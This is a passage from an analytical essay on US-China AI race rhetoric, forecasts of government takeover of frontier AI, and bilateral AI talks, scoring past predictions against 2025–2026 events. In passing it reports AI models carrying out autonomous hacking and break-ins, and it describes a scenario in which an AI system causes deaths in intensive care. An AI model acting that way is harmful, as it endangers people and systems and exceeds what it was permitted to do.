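- An actual race is dangerous whoever wins, because competitors neglect safety and conflict becomes more likely.
- A victory is dangerous because it gives one group a great deal of power over everyone else.

The two Cambridge researchers wanted AI researchers to describe the technology in ways that encourage collaboration. They also conceded that talk of a race reflected real changes, including companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's announced goals.

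In their November 2018 essay *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding warned against zero-sum thinking, which treats every Chinese gain as an American loss. They noted that the phrase "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. Part of that increase came from a general boom in writing about AI. CSET searched more than 4,000 articles from three publications and found that the number describing AI as a competition grew between 2012 and 2019, but that their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

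CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argued that the real danger for a country was that believing it was in a race would lead it to rush out unsafe systems, not that it would fall behind. Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019) predicted more specifically that winner-takes-all talk would push the American and Chinese technology sectors apart.

### How words could start a race

The critics have a feedback loop in mind. Each step should leave its own kind of evidence.

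| Step | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|
| Officials describe AI development as a race. | Speeches and reports that name a rival and a prize |
| They raise budgets, restrict exports or loosen safety rules. | Decisions that officials justify by the race |
| The rival government sees these measures as hostile and responds. | Statements or internal papers that cite the measures, followed by new policies |
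| Officials treat the response as proof that they were right. | Later speeches and reports that use the response as a reason to go faster |

International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which one country arms to protect itself, its rival takes this as preparation for an attack, and both end up less safe. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that race talk "manufactures" such a dilemma.

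Whether a warning can start a race depends on what a country gains by racing alone. Suppose two countries each get a payoff of 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A country that thinks its rival will race with probability $p$ expects $4(1-p)$ from holding back and $3(1-p) + 2p = 3 - p$ from racing, so it should hold back as long as $p$ is below one third. A speech that raises $p$ from 20% to 40% could therefore start a race that neither country wanted.

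Now suppose that a country gets 5 if it races alone. Racing is then worth $5 - 3p$, which is more than the $4(1-p)$ from not racing, whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore race regardless of any speeches.

Game theorists call the first case a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Graylin argues that Washington treats the whole contest as a prisoner's dilemma, although the commercial part looks more like a stag hunt. Much of the disagreement about race talk is about which game the countries are playing. People who expect the first country with AGI to gain lasting dominance think the reward for racing while others hold back is enormous, so they see little harm in saying so.

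### American reports and policies

There is plenty of evidence for the first step, the spread of arms-race talk. By late 2019 it had reached the Democratic presidential debates, where Andrew Yang said the United States was potentially losing "the AI arms race to China", according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, was more influential. In 2021 it warned that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans", and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but fell well short of a fivefold increase. It also reports that Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission,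 moved to the White House and helped prepare the export controls of October 2022.

This sequence fits the second step of the loop. But the commission was also reacting to China's actual plans and progress, and it might have recommended the same measures without calling the situation a race.

The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and opened it by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". The plan's main proposals include removing regulations and building data centres faster. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, later ordered the military to integrate AI quickly and accepted the trade-off that the critics had feared, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

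However, race talk has supported opposite policies. Biden's advisers believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which was an argument for selling chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. The loosening also suggests that officials sometimes choose a policy for other reasons and then use the race to defend it.

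Talk of a race hasn't prevented every safety measure, either. California and New York passed laws on frontier models, and Trump, who says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", got six company leaders to sign the White House Accord.

### Companies that cite China

Technology companies have used China as an argument against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI".

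According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In its 2025 submission on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar appeals to Chinese or global competition in the submissions from Anthropic and Google.

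It is much harder to show that these appeals changed anyone's mind. The best evidence comes from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyzes Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often linked light regulation to American values and rivalry with other countries, and several senators then made the same link. But the senators may have agreed already, because CSET had found that the Senate, the Defense Department and the technology sector were the main American sources of race talk aimed at changing policy.

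Some of the critics' evidence overlaps too. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind much of Transformer's article, so the article and Ó hÉigeartaigh's papers are not independent confirmation of each other. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which financed some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. That gives Transformer less reason to exaggerate the think tanks' role.

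### How China has responded

The Chinese government has responded to American chip policy. In the summer of 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged security risk in the company's chips. UTS (2025), an Australian university, expected this to make China push harder for self-sufficiency. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites reports that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and that the Bank of China announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying them.

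Some Chinese scholars also see American policy as an attempt to hold their country back. Fudan University's AI governance centre writes that the Biden administration focused on controlling what China needs to build frontier AI. That fairly describes the purpose of the export controls, so Chinese officials could have reached the same conclusion from the controls alone, without any American speeches.

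There is less evidence that the words themselves mattered. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant there said its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted this kind of effect, but this is a single remark. China's official plan that month was about global AI governance. It may have been sincere, or the government may have wanted to look more responsible than Washington.

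The last step of the loop came after DeepSeek released R1, when David Sacks said the model showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Sacks was treating DeepSeek's success as a move by a rival state, though DeepSeek was a private company and, by Graylin's account, the Chinese government had known little about its work.

China has therefore responded mainly to restrictions on chips, and mainly by trying to depend less on American suppliers. Each new restriction strengthens the case for Chinese chips, and progress on those chips worries American officials. This feedback loop is different from a race to build superintelligence.

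### Which race China is running

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in his 2025 paper on race rhetoric than he had in 2018. He concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

Chinese policy documents give him some support. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about efficient models, widespread use and AI in machines such as robots. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes a strategy of winning foreign users with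 cheap, open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost about $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for GPT-5.5.

Others think this contrast is too simple. Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time. American Affairs reports that Chinese opinion on AGI is divided and that some researchers, especially at start-ups that develop models, share the American view of its importance. Most of the evidence is consistent with both positions.

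| Evidence | China mainly wants widespread use | China also wants to lead at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Official plans barely mention AGI. | AGI is a low priority. | A government may keep such a goal quiet. |
| Chinese companies spend far less on compute. | They can build useful products without it. | They would spend more if they could get the chips. |
| The government limits purchases of Nvidia chips. | It is in no hurry to reach AGI. | It wants its own chips for a longer contest. |
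| DeepSeek and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI. | The companies' aims are not the state's. | The state can back them if they get close. |

The limits on Nvidia purchases are the best evidence against an all-out Chinese race. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within a few years would want its companies to have the best available chips now. Transformer adds that Beijing has not concentrated the country's compute, as a state AGI project would require. Osaji describes a national network that pools data centres, but it is meant to let companies use idle machines cheaply.

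The evidence about spending is weaker, because it is hard to tell how far China's spending reflects its aims and how far it reflects its constraints. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer chips and less money. If so, their priorities could change once chips became plentiful.

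### Explanations that do not depend on talk

The rivalry is older than most of the race talk, and on some accounts politicians started talking about a race because they could see one coming. American fears of losing a race grew largely in response to China's 2017 plan. Hogarth's essay *AI Nationalism* (June 2018) predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would itself cause instability between states. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (September 2018) forecast many AI arms races among many countries, because AI is a general-purpose technology with both civilian and military uses.

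Commercial competition can also explain most of the speed. Google rushed out a chatbot in 2023 because of OpenAI, and a critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* writes that the existing AGI race is mainly between American companies. If that is right, talk about China did not start the race, though it may have helped the companies avoid rules that would have slowed it.

A country can enter an arms race because it overestimates its rival. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the Manhattan Project, but Germany gave up on a comparable effort in 1942. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" when the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. In both cases the fear was sincere and led the United States to build weapons. These examples support the critics' claim that mistaken beliefs can speed up a dangerous technology, but they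 don't show that the current belief is mistaken.

### The case for calling it a race

Defenders of the arms-race description say the competition matters even if China isn't chasing superintelligence, because a country that fell behind in military AI would be in danger even if its rival's lead was a by-product of commercial success. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre agree with the critics that a sprint to AGI is the wrong picture, but they count at least five races with China, including those to innovate, to use AI in national security and to spread it through the economy. In a paper for the Hoover Institution (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes two real races, one between companies and one between superpowers, with hardly any controls on either.

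Talk of a race can be useful as well as accurate, because it helps officials win money they might not otherwise get for research, security and power plants. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would allow time for safety, since the leader could slow down at the critical moment. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the greatest risk of miscalculation comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so faster development could make the world more stable.

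Arbel and Tokson answer that AI has no finish line and that a leader's breakthroughs help its rivals catch up. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek's R1 soon followed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would use its lead to work on safety, and warn that racing would make each side less certain of the other's strength. Kreps's argument works only if a shorter period of uncertainty is not also more dangerous.

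When American politicians warn their voters about an arms race, Beijing hears them too. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that China might act pre-emptively if it took Western talk of domination seriously. Defenders of such warnings can reply that Beijing judges the United States mostly by its chip controls and data centres, and China's conduct since 2022 supports that claim.

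### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Talk of an AI race would keep spreading in American policy (implied by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh). | Borne out |
| Race talk would push the two countries' technology sectors apart (Nextgov). | Partly borne out |
| There would be many AI arms races instead of a contest between the United States and China (CNAS). | Partly borne out |
| Race talk would help to cause a race between the United States and China (the feedback loop). | Cannot be scored |

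In 2017 people discussed an AI race at conferences and in newspaper articles, and by 2025 the race was in the title of the US national AI plan. The American and Chinese technology sectors have moved apart more in chips than in models. For example, the American company Cursor built a coding model by adapting Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Military AI has spread beyond the two countries, and Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can select and attack targets without explicit human permission. But the United States and China still dominate frontier models.

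The claim that talk caused the race is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened if American officials had described AI differently after 2017. The critics also deny that China is racing to superintelligence, so the outcome they warned about has not fully happened. If China did start such a race, the best evidence for the feedback loop would be internal Chinese documents that gave American statements, and not only American chip restrictions, as a reason.

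## Forecasts that governments would take over frontier AI

People who saw AI development as an arms race often expected governments to run it. Some forecasters thought that AI capable of deciding a war would end up under the same kind of control as nuclear weapons, which no government lets a private company own. Others expected governments to gain power over AI companies gradually, through contracts and rules.

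### A ladder of state involvement

The ways in which a government can involve itself in AI development form a rough ladder, from the least control to the most.

| Rung | What the government does | What it can then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | It pays to use models that companies have built. | How it uses those models, within the contract |
| Funding | It pays for research or computers. | Which projects get its money |
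| Licensing | It requires permission to train, release or export a model. | Whether and when a company may go ahead |
| Compelling | It orders a company to accept a contract or supply a service. | Particular things that the company does |
| Owning shares | It buys part or all of a company. | Whatever a shareholder of that size can decide |
| Commanding | It runs frontier development as a single national project. | What researchers build, where, and for whom |

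Government involvement counts as nationalization only if the government commands a project or owns enough of a company to control it. The order is approximate. For example, the US government bought almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but took no board seat, which gave it less control than a power to refuse licences would have.

A government can also control frontier AI in practice without owning the companies that develop it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the United States might do this with the Defense Production Act of 1950. The president can use the act to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and to control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government used the act to take most of the country's AI chips for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. The AI companies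 would still be private, but they would have to work on the government's project or stop developing frontier models.

### Where each forecast falls

Of these forecasts, Aschenbrenner's involved the most government control. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, that Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He expected all this to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He did not think the researchers had to become government employees. The companies might instead contract with the Pentagon, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with it.

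The government would formally be a buyer, but if it decided who did the research and where, it would be in control whatever the contract said. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner called for "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was a prediction and not a proposal, although he also described the project as the only sane option.

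The *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else its first recommendation. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before all others. These measures would fund and compel companies, but the recommendation includes nothing like the secret towns and government-run laboratories of the original Manhattan Project.

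*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which governments take increasing control of AI development. The Pentagon quietly signs a contract with the leading American company in late 2026, several months after China has nationalized its AI developers and pooled about half of its AI compute. When China steals a model in February 2027, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team. By that autumn, a joint committee of officials and executives manages the company. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival projects and transfer most of their compute to the leading company.

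Soon after Aschenbrenner's essays, other writers argued that a Manhattan Project for AI was the wrong model, and some called their alternative "soft nationalization". They expected the government to use a different tool for each concern, such as security rules to prevent theft, export licences to limit the spread of dangerous models, and contracts for military use. Full ownership would be a last resort because it would cost too much, lead to lawsuits and damage the industry that gave America its lead. A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, describes a similar approach. In it, after an AI system causes deaths in intensive care, the White House assigns more federal overseers to each AGI company in the summer of 2027, and Congress requires the companies to give the Energy Department their weights for security testing.

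### Why the state was expected to step in

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. Whoever controlled the AI would then control the strongest military force in the world, and he thought no government would leave that to a company's chief executive. He pointed out that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

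His next reason was the risk of theft. He thought that much of the vetting and physical protection needed to keep out Chinese intelligence could come only from a government. Another reason was the cost, which he put in the trillions, so Congress would have to be involved.

Aschenbrenner's last reason was danger. He did not trust competing companies to be careful enough, and he thought ordinary regulation would be too slow, because at the critical stage the situation would change every week and somebody would have to make quick decisions on poor information.

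He expected officials to ignore all this until something frightened them, such as an AI that hacked critical systems on its own or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. He compared this to the Covid-19 pandemic. In early March 2020 many American politicians were dismissing the virus, but within weeks Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

Most of these reasons support some state involvement but do not require a government to take over AI development. A government can buy AI for its armed forces, use export licences to keep models from an enemy, and help private companies with security. The argument from danger is a stronger case for a takeover, since rivals who need to slow down together need someone to enforce the slowdown. A regulator could do that if it had months to act, so the disagreement about nationalization is partly about how suddenly the most dangerous systems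 will arrive.

### Reasons to doubt a takeover

The Manhattan Project needed public money because nobody could sell atomic bombs. AI companies have customers, and investors have so far paid for their growth. Basu reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was looking for new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A government buying the company would have to pay around that much, and one that seized it would owe its shareholders compensation. This objection to the takeover forecasts would weaken if the best models became too dangerous to sell, because investors would then have little reason to fund them.

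A government could also take over a company and lose what made it valuable. Much of a laboratory's skill is tacit knowledge that its staff learned by practice and never wrote down. jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, treats this knowledge and the effects of coercion as central to the question. The government can seize weights and computers, but it cannot make researchers have good ideas, and they may quit. In the *AI 2027* story, the White House considers replacing the company's chief executive but gives up when the employees protest. But many physicists joined the Manhattan Project willingly because they feared Germany, and AI researchers might do the same if they believed in the threat.

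Secrecy would slow the work, because researchers who cannot discuss it with other teams will repeat one another's mistakes, and many of the best people in American laboratories are foreign citizens who might not get a clearance. Aschenbrenner himself expected researchers to be constantly monitored and less free to leave. State control also does not guarantee security, since Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed on details of the bomb.

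*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a government AI project built from existing components might contain Chinese surveillance or sabotage tools from the start. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and other data centre parts come from supply chains that China could tamper with. Moving production to the United States would take years, so a government that began a crash programme in 2027 would have to choose between starting quickly and using parts it could trust.

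### What the US government has done

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the order compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), the Energy Department is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud services and federal datasets into one platform for science and security. This gave the government a better way to use computers and data, much of which it already owned, but no authority over what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google build. The mission therefore counts as government funding rather than the predicted takeover.

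The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 was a more serious test of state power. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused because it wanted to keep its bans on use in autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to change Anthropic's terms of service, as jhallard describes, and then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant mainly for suppliers with ties to hostile countries. The threat and the label were hard to reconcile, because invoking the act would have implied that the armed forces needed Claude, while the label implied that they could not safely use it.

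A federal court issued an injunction against the label. The Pentagon also told its staff to phase out Anthropic's products, but some agencies kept using them under transitional arrangements, and the National Security Agency kept using Claude Mythos Preview, according to Fudan University. The Pentagon therefore gained little direct power over Anthropic. It showed that it could threaten to compel a developer, which may make other companies more compliant, but it did not test in court whether the Defense Production Act allows such compulsion.

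On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that turned the Pentagon's position in the dispute into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden memorandum from 2024 and gave the government these powers over its suppliers:

- Security agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
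- They must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. The rule covers subcontractors too.
- An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year when national security requires it, and must report it to two of the president's assistants.

In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the policy to affect AI companies mainly through contract requirements. A supplier that wants military business gives up the power to switch its model off, while a company that sells nothing to the security agencies, directly or as a subcontractor, can largely ignore the memorandum. The government is acting here as a buyer, though a very demanding one. Fudan University's conclusion that American companies have less and less room to set their own limits is fair for military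 work, but the memorandum does not tell companies what to offer anyone else.

NSPM-11 is in some ways the opposite of a single national project. It blames earlier governments for depending too much on single suppliers and orders agencies to bring in models from several companies quickly. The Pentagon had already agreed in May with eight firms, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to run their AI on its classified networks. NSPM-11 offers help with protecting models from theft only to "willing" companies. However, the White House also ordered or allowed several things that a government would need if it later decided to run its own project. It asked for plans for high-security AI computing centres, let agencies develop their own AI, and ordered work on a reserve of outside experts who could help in a crisis.

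The strongest use of state power came a week after the memorandum. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were now subject to export controls covering every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Anthropic could not easily separate those users from the rest, and it switched off both models worldwide, then sent technical staff to the Commerce Department to negotiate their return. The department relied on an existing law on emerging technologies. It had in effect become a licensing authority for a frontier model without a new act of Congress, even though government access to new models before release was still voluntary under an order signed ten days earlier. By the autumn Anthropic was selling newer Fable models.

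Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. It is a coordinating group and does not build AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Ruberry (2026) adds in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are members, and that the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027.

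The force has since pressed the companies to report incidents and to meet deadlines under the voluntary White House Accord. Its members can use the powers of their own departments, and one member, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies. But the announcement gave the force no new power to license, compel or own anything. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

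Official names are an unreliable sign of a government takeover. Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and in November the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. It was the same office under a new name, not the project that Aschenbrenner predicted. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that experts wanted the Pentagon to tell the public more about the office, as it used to. If the office becomes more secretive, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the government has moved from buying AI to controlling its development.

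### China has not merged its companies

Forecasters more often expected central command in China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in 2024 that the Communist Party's "centralized top-down approach" recalled the Mao era. To show that the state was increasing its control over the economy, it noted that state-owned firms made up 54% of the market value of the 100 largest listed Chinese companies in June 2024. That figure is weak evidence about AI, because several of the leading developers were young, unlisted private companies.

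In *AI 2027*, China nationalizes AI in mid-2026. Instead, Moonshot and Z.ai kept releasing competing models that summer. China could in principle also have a secret military project, but one that took half the country's AI compute would be hard to hide, because the private companies would no longer have the chips to train models like these.

The Chinese government still has a good deal of power over its developers, at the low and middle levels of control. It reviews chatbots before companies offer them to the public, and it decides which companies may buy Nvidia's chips. State banks and funds supply money. State-backed investors also hold 1% stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, which can give officials a say that ordinary small shareholders lack.

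China therefore has more regular control over its AI companies than the United States, although it was Washington that forced a leading developer to withdraw its best models. Beijing could probably merge its companies faster than Washington could, because no independent court would block it. It has not done so, which suggests that it sees more advantage in competition or does not expect AGI soon enough to justify the disruption.

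### Verdicts by rung

| Rung | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | The Pentagon would quietly contract with the leading company in late 2026 (*AI 2027*). | Partly borne out |
| Funding | Congress should pay for a Manhattan Project-like programme (the commission). | Cannot be scored |
| Licensing | The government would gain control step by step through contracts and rules (the gradual view). | Borne out |
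| Compelling | Companies would have to give the Energy Department their weights in 2027 (AI Futures Project). | Not yet due |
| Commanding | China would nationalize AI by mid-2026 (*AI 2027*). | Not borne out |
| Commanding | The United States would have a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner). | Not yet due |

None of these forecasts depended on the US government buying a minority stake in an AI company, and none of the 2025 and 2026 measures gave it such a stake. The Pentagon signed contracts with AI companies, but it did so earlier than *AI 2027* predicted, publicly, and with several companies. The commission made a recommendation, so there is no forecast to score for accuracy.

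The gradual view has done best so far, but it was also the easiest forecast to get right, because almost any new rule for AI would fit it. Governments already regulate aircraft and medicines closely, and nobody calls those industries nationalized. The view's more informative claim, that the government would stop short of ownership, could still turn out to be wrong.

Events in 2026 count somewhat against Aschenbrenner's account of how a takeover would start. He named autonomous hacking as one of the shocks that would push the US government to act. Claude Mythos Preview in April and the later break-ins by OpenAI's models came close to such a shock, but the government responded with a task force and a voluntary accord. Aschenbrenner can answer that he expected officials to act late. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939, and the full-scale American effort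 began only in December 1941, 28 months later. The same delay from April 2026 would last until August 2028, four months before his deadline.

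## Cooperation between the United States and China

If two rival governments can each order their own AI companies to stop, they could also agree that both will give that order. The United States and China have held talks or announced understandings on AI several times since November 2023, but they have not agreed to slow its development.

### What forecasters expected

Pessimists thought that rivalry would prevent any useful agreement. In April 2023 Eric Schmidt opposed the proposed six-month pause because it would "simply benefit China". He assumed that China would not join. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful". He reasoned that governments that feared superintelligence would also see that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Either side could then break a treaty and win before the other could respond. He thought a deal was more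 plausible once the United States was clearly ahead and could offer China a share of the benefits.

Others expected the danger to lead to something like nuclear arms control. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison urged the American and Chinese governments to start talks in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (October 2023). In both endings of *AI 2027*, AI systems help the two countries negotiate a deal in 2028 or 2029.

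Some proposals sought only narrow agreements on particular dangers. Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, suggested a shared commitment to human control of nuclear launches and rules for encounters between autonomous military vehicles, modelled on the 1972 agreement on how American and Soviet warships should behave near each other. In the same year, the National Security Commission on AI recommended that Washington ask China and Russia to promise that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons. These proposals rested on the expectation that rivals could agree about accidents before they agreed to limit their technology.

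### Why agreement looked difficult

Verification is the biggest technical problem. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a frontier model or recommending videos. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that reproduced the snapshots.

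If a forbidden training run uses a fraction $f$ of a country's declared chips and inspectors examine $n$ of them, the chance that they pick at least one of the offending chips is about

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

If the run uses 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The calculation covers only declared chips, so inspectors would also need to locate all the undeclared ones. No country has accepted inspections of this kind.

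Mistrust makes even simple arrangements unreliable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A telephone line is of little use if one side stops answering when relations are bad, because that is when it is most needed.

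Chip controls give China a grievance to raise in any talks, and the United States could also trade them away. American officials have not wanted to do so because they think the controls protect the American lead.

Because one country is ahead, the two would also prefer different terms for a slowdown. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries agree to a one-year pause. If each has to stop at its current level, the United States keeps its lead. If both may advance up to the current American level, China catches up after eight months. China would prefer the second rule and the United States the first, even if both sincerely wanted to slow down.

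### Agreements under Biden

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies.

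The declaration is a political statement with no enforceable obligations. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of countries that did not include China agreed with leading companies on testing new models before release. The summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which is probably its most lasting product.

Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California. The South China Morning Post had reported, citing unnamed sources, that they would pledge to ban AI from autonomous weapons and from the control of nuclear warheads. They agreed only that their governments would talk about the risks of AI.

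Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. China had never before made such a commitment jointly with the United States, but the statement was not a treaty and neither side offered a way to verify compliance.

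The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the information on which a leader bases that decision. An AI system could still warn of incoming missiles and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation. The statement therefore committed the United States to less than its 2022 nuclear policy, in which it had already promised to keep a human involved in actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

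### Talks with Trump

The United States and China swapped roles at the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. China joined about 60 countries in a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the Trump administration refused to sign.

Trump and Xi agreed to talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the first session took place in September. China's Commerce Ministry said the session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Being tied to the trade talks gives the AI talks a regular schedule and senior officials, but it also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt them.

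On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. He wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal excluded chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

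Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, wrote on 25 September, the week of Xi's state visit to Washington, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced an agreement late that night, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical.

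| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

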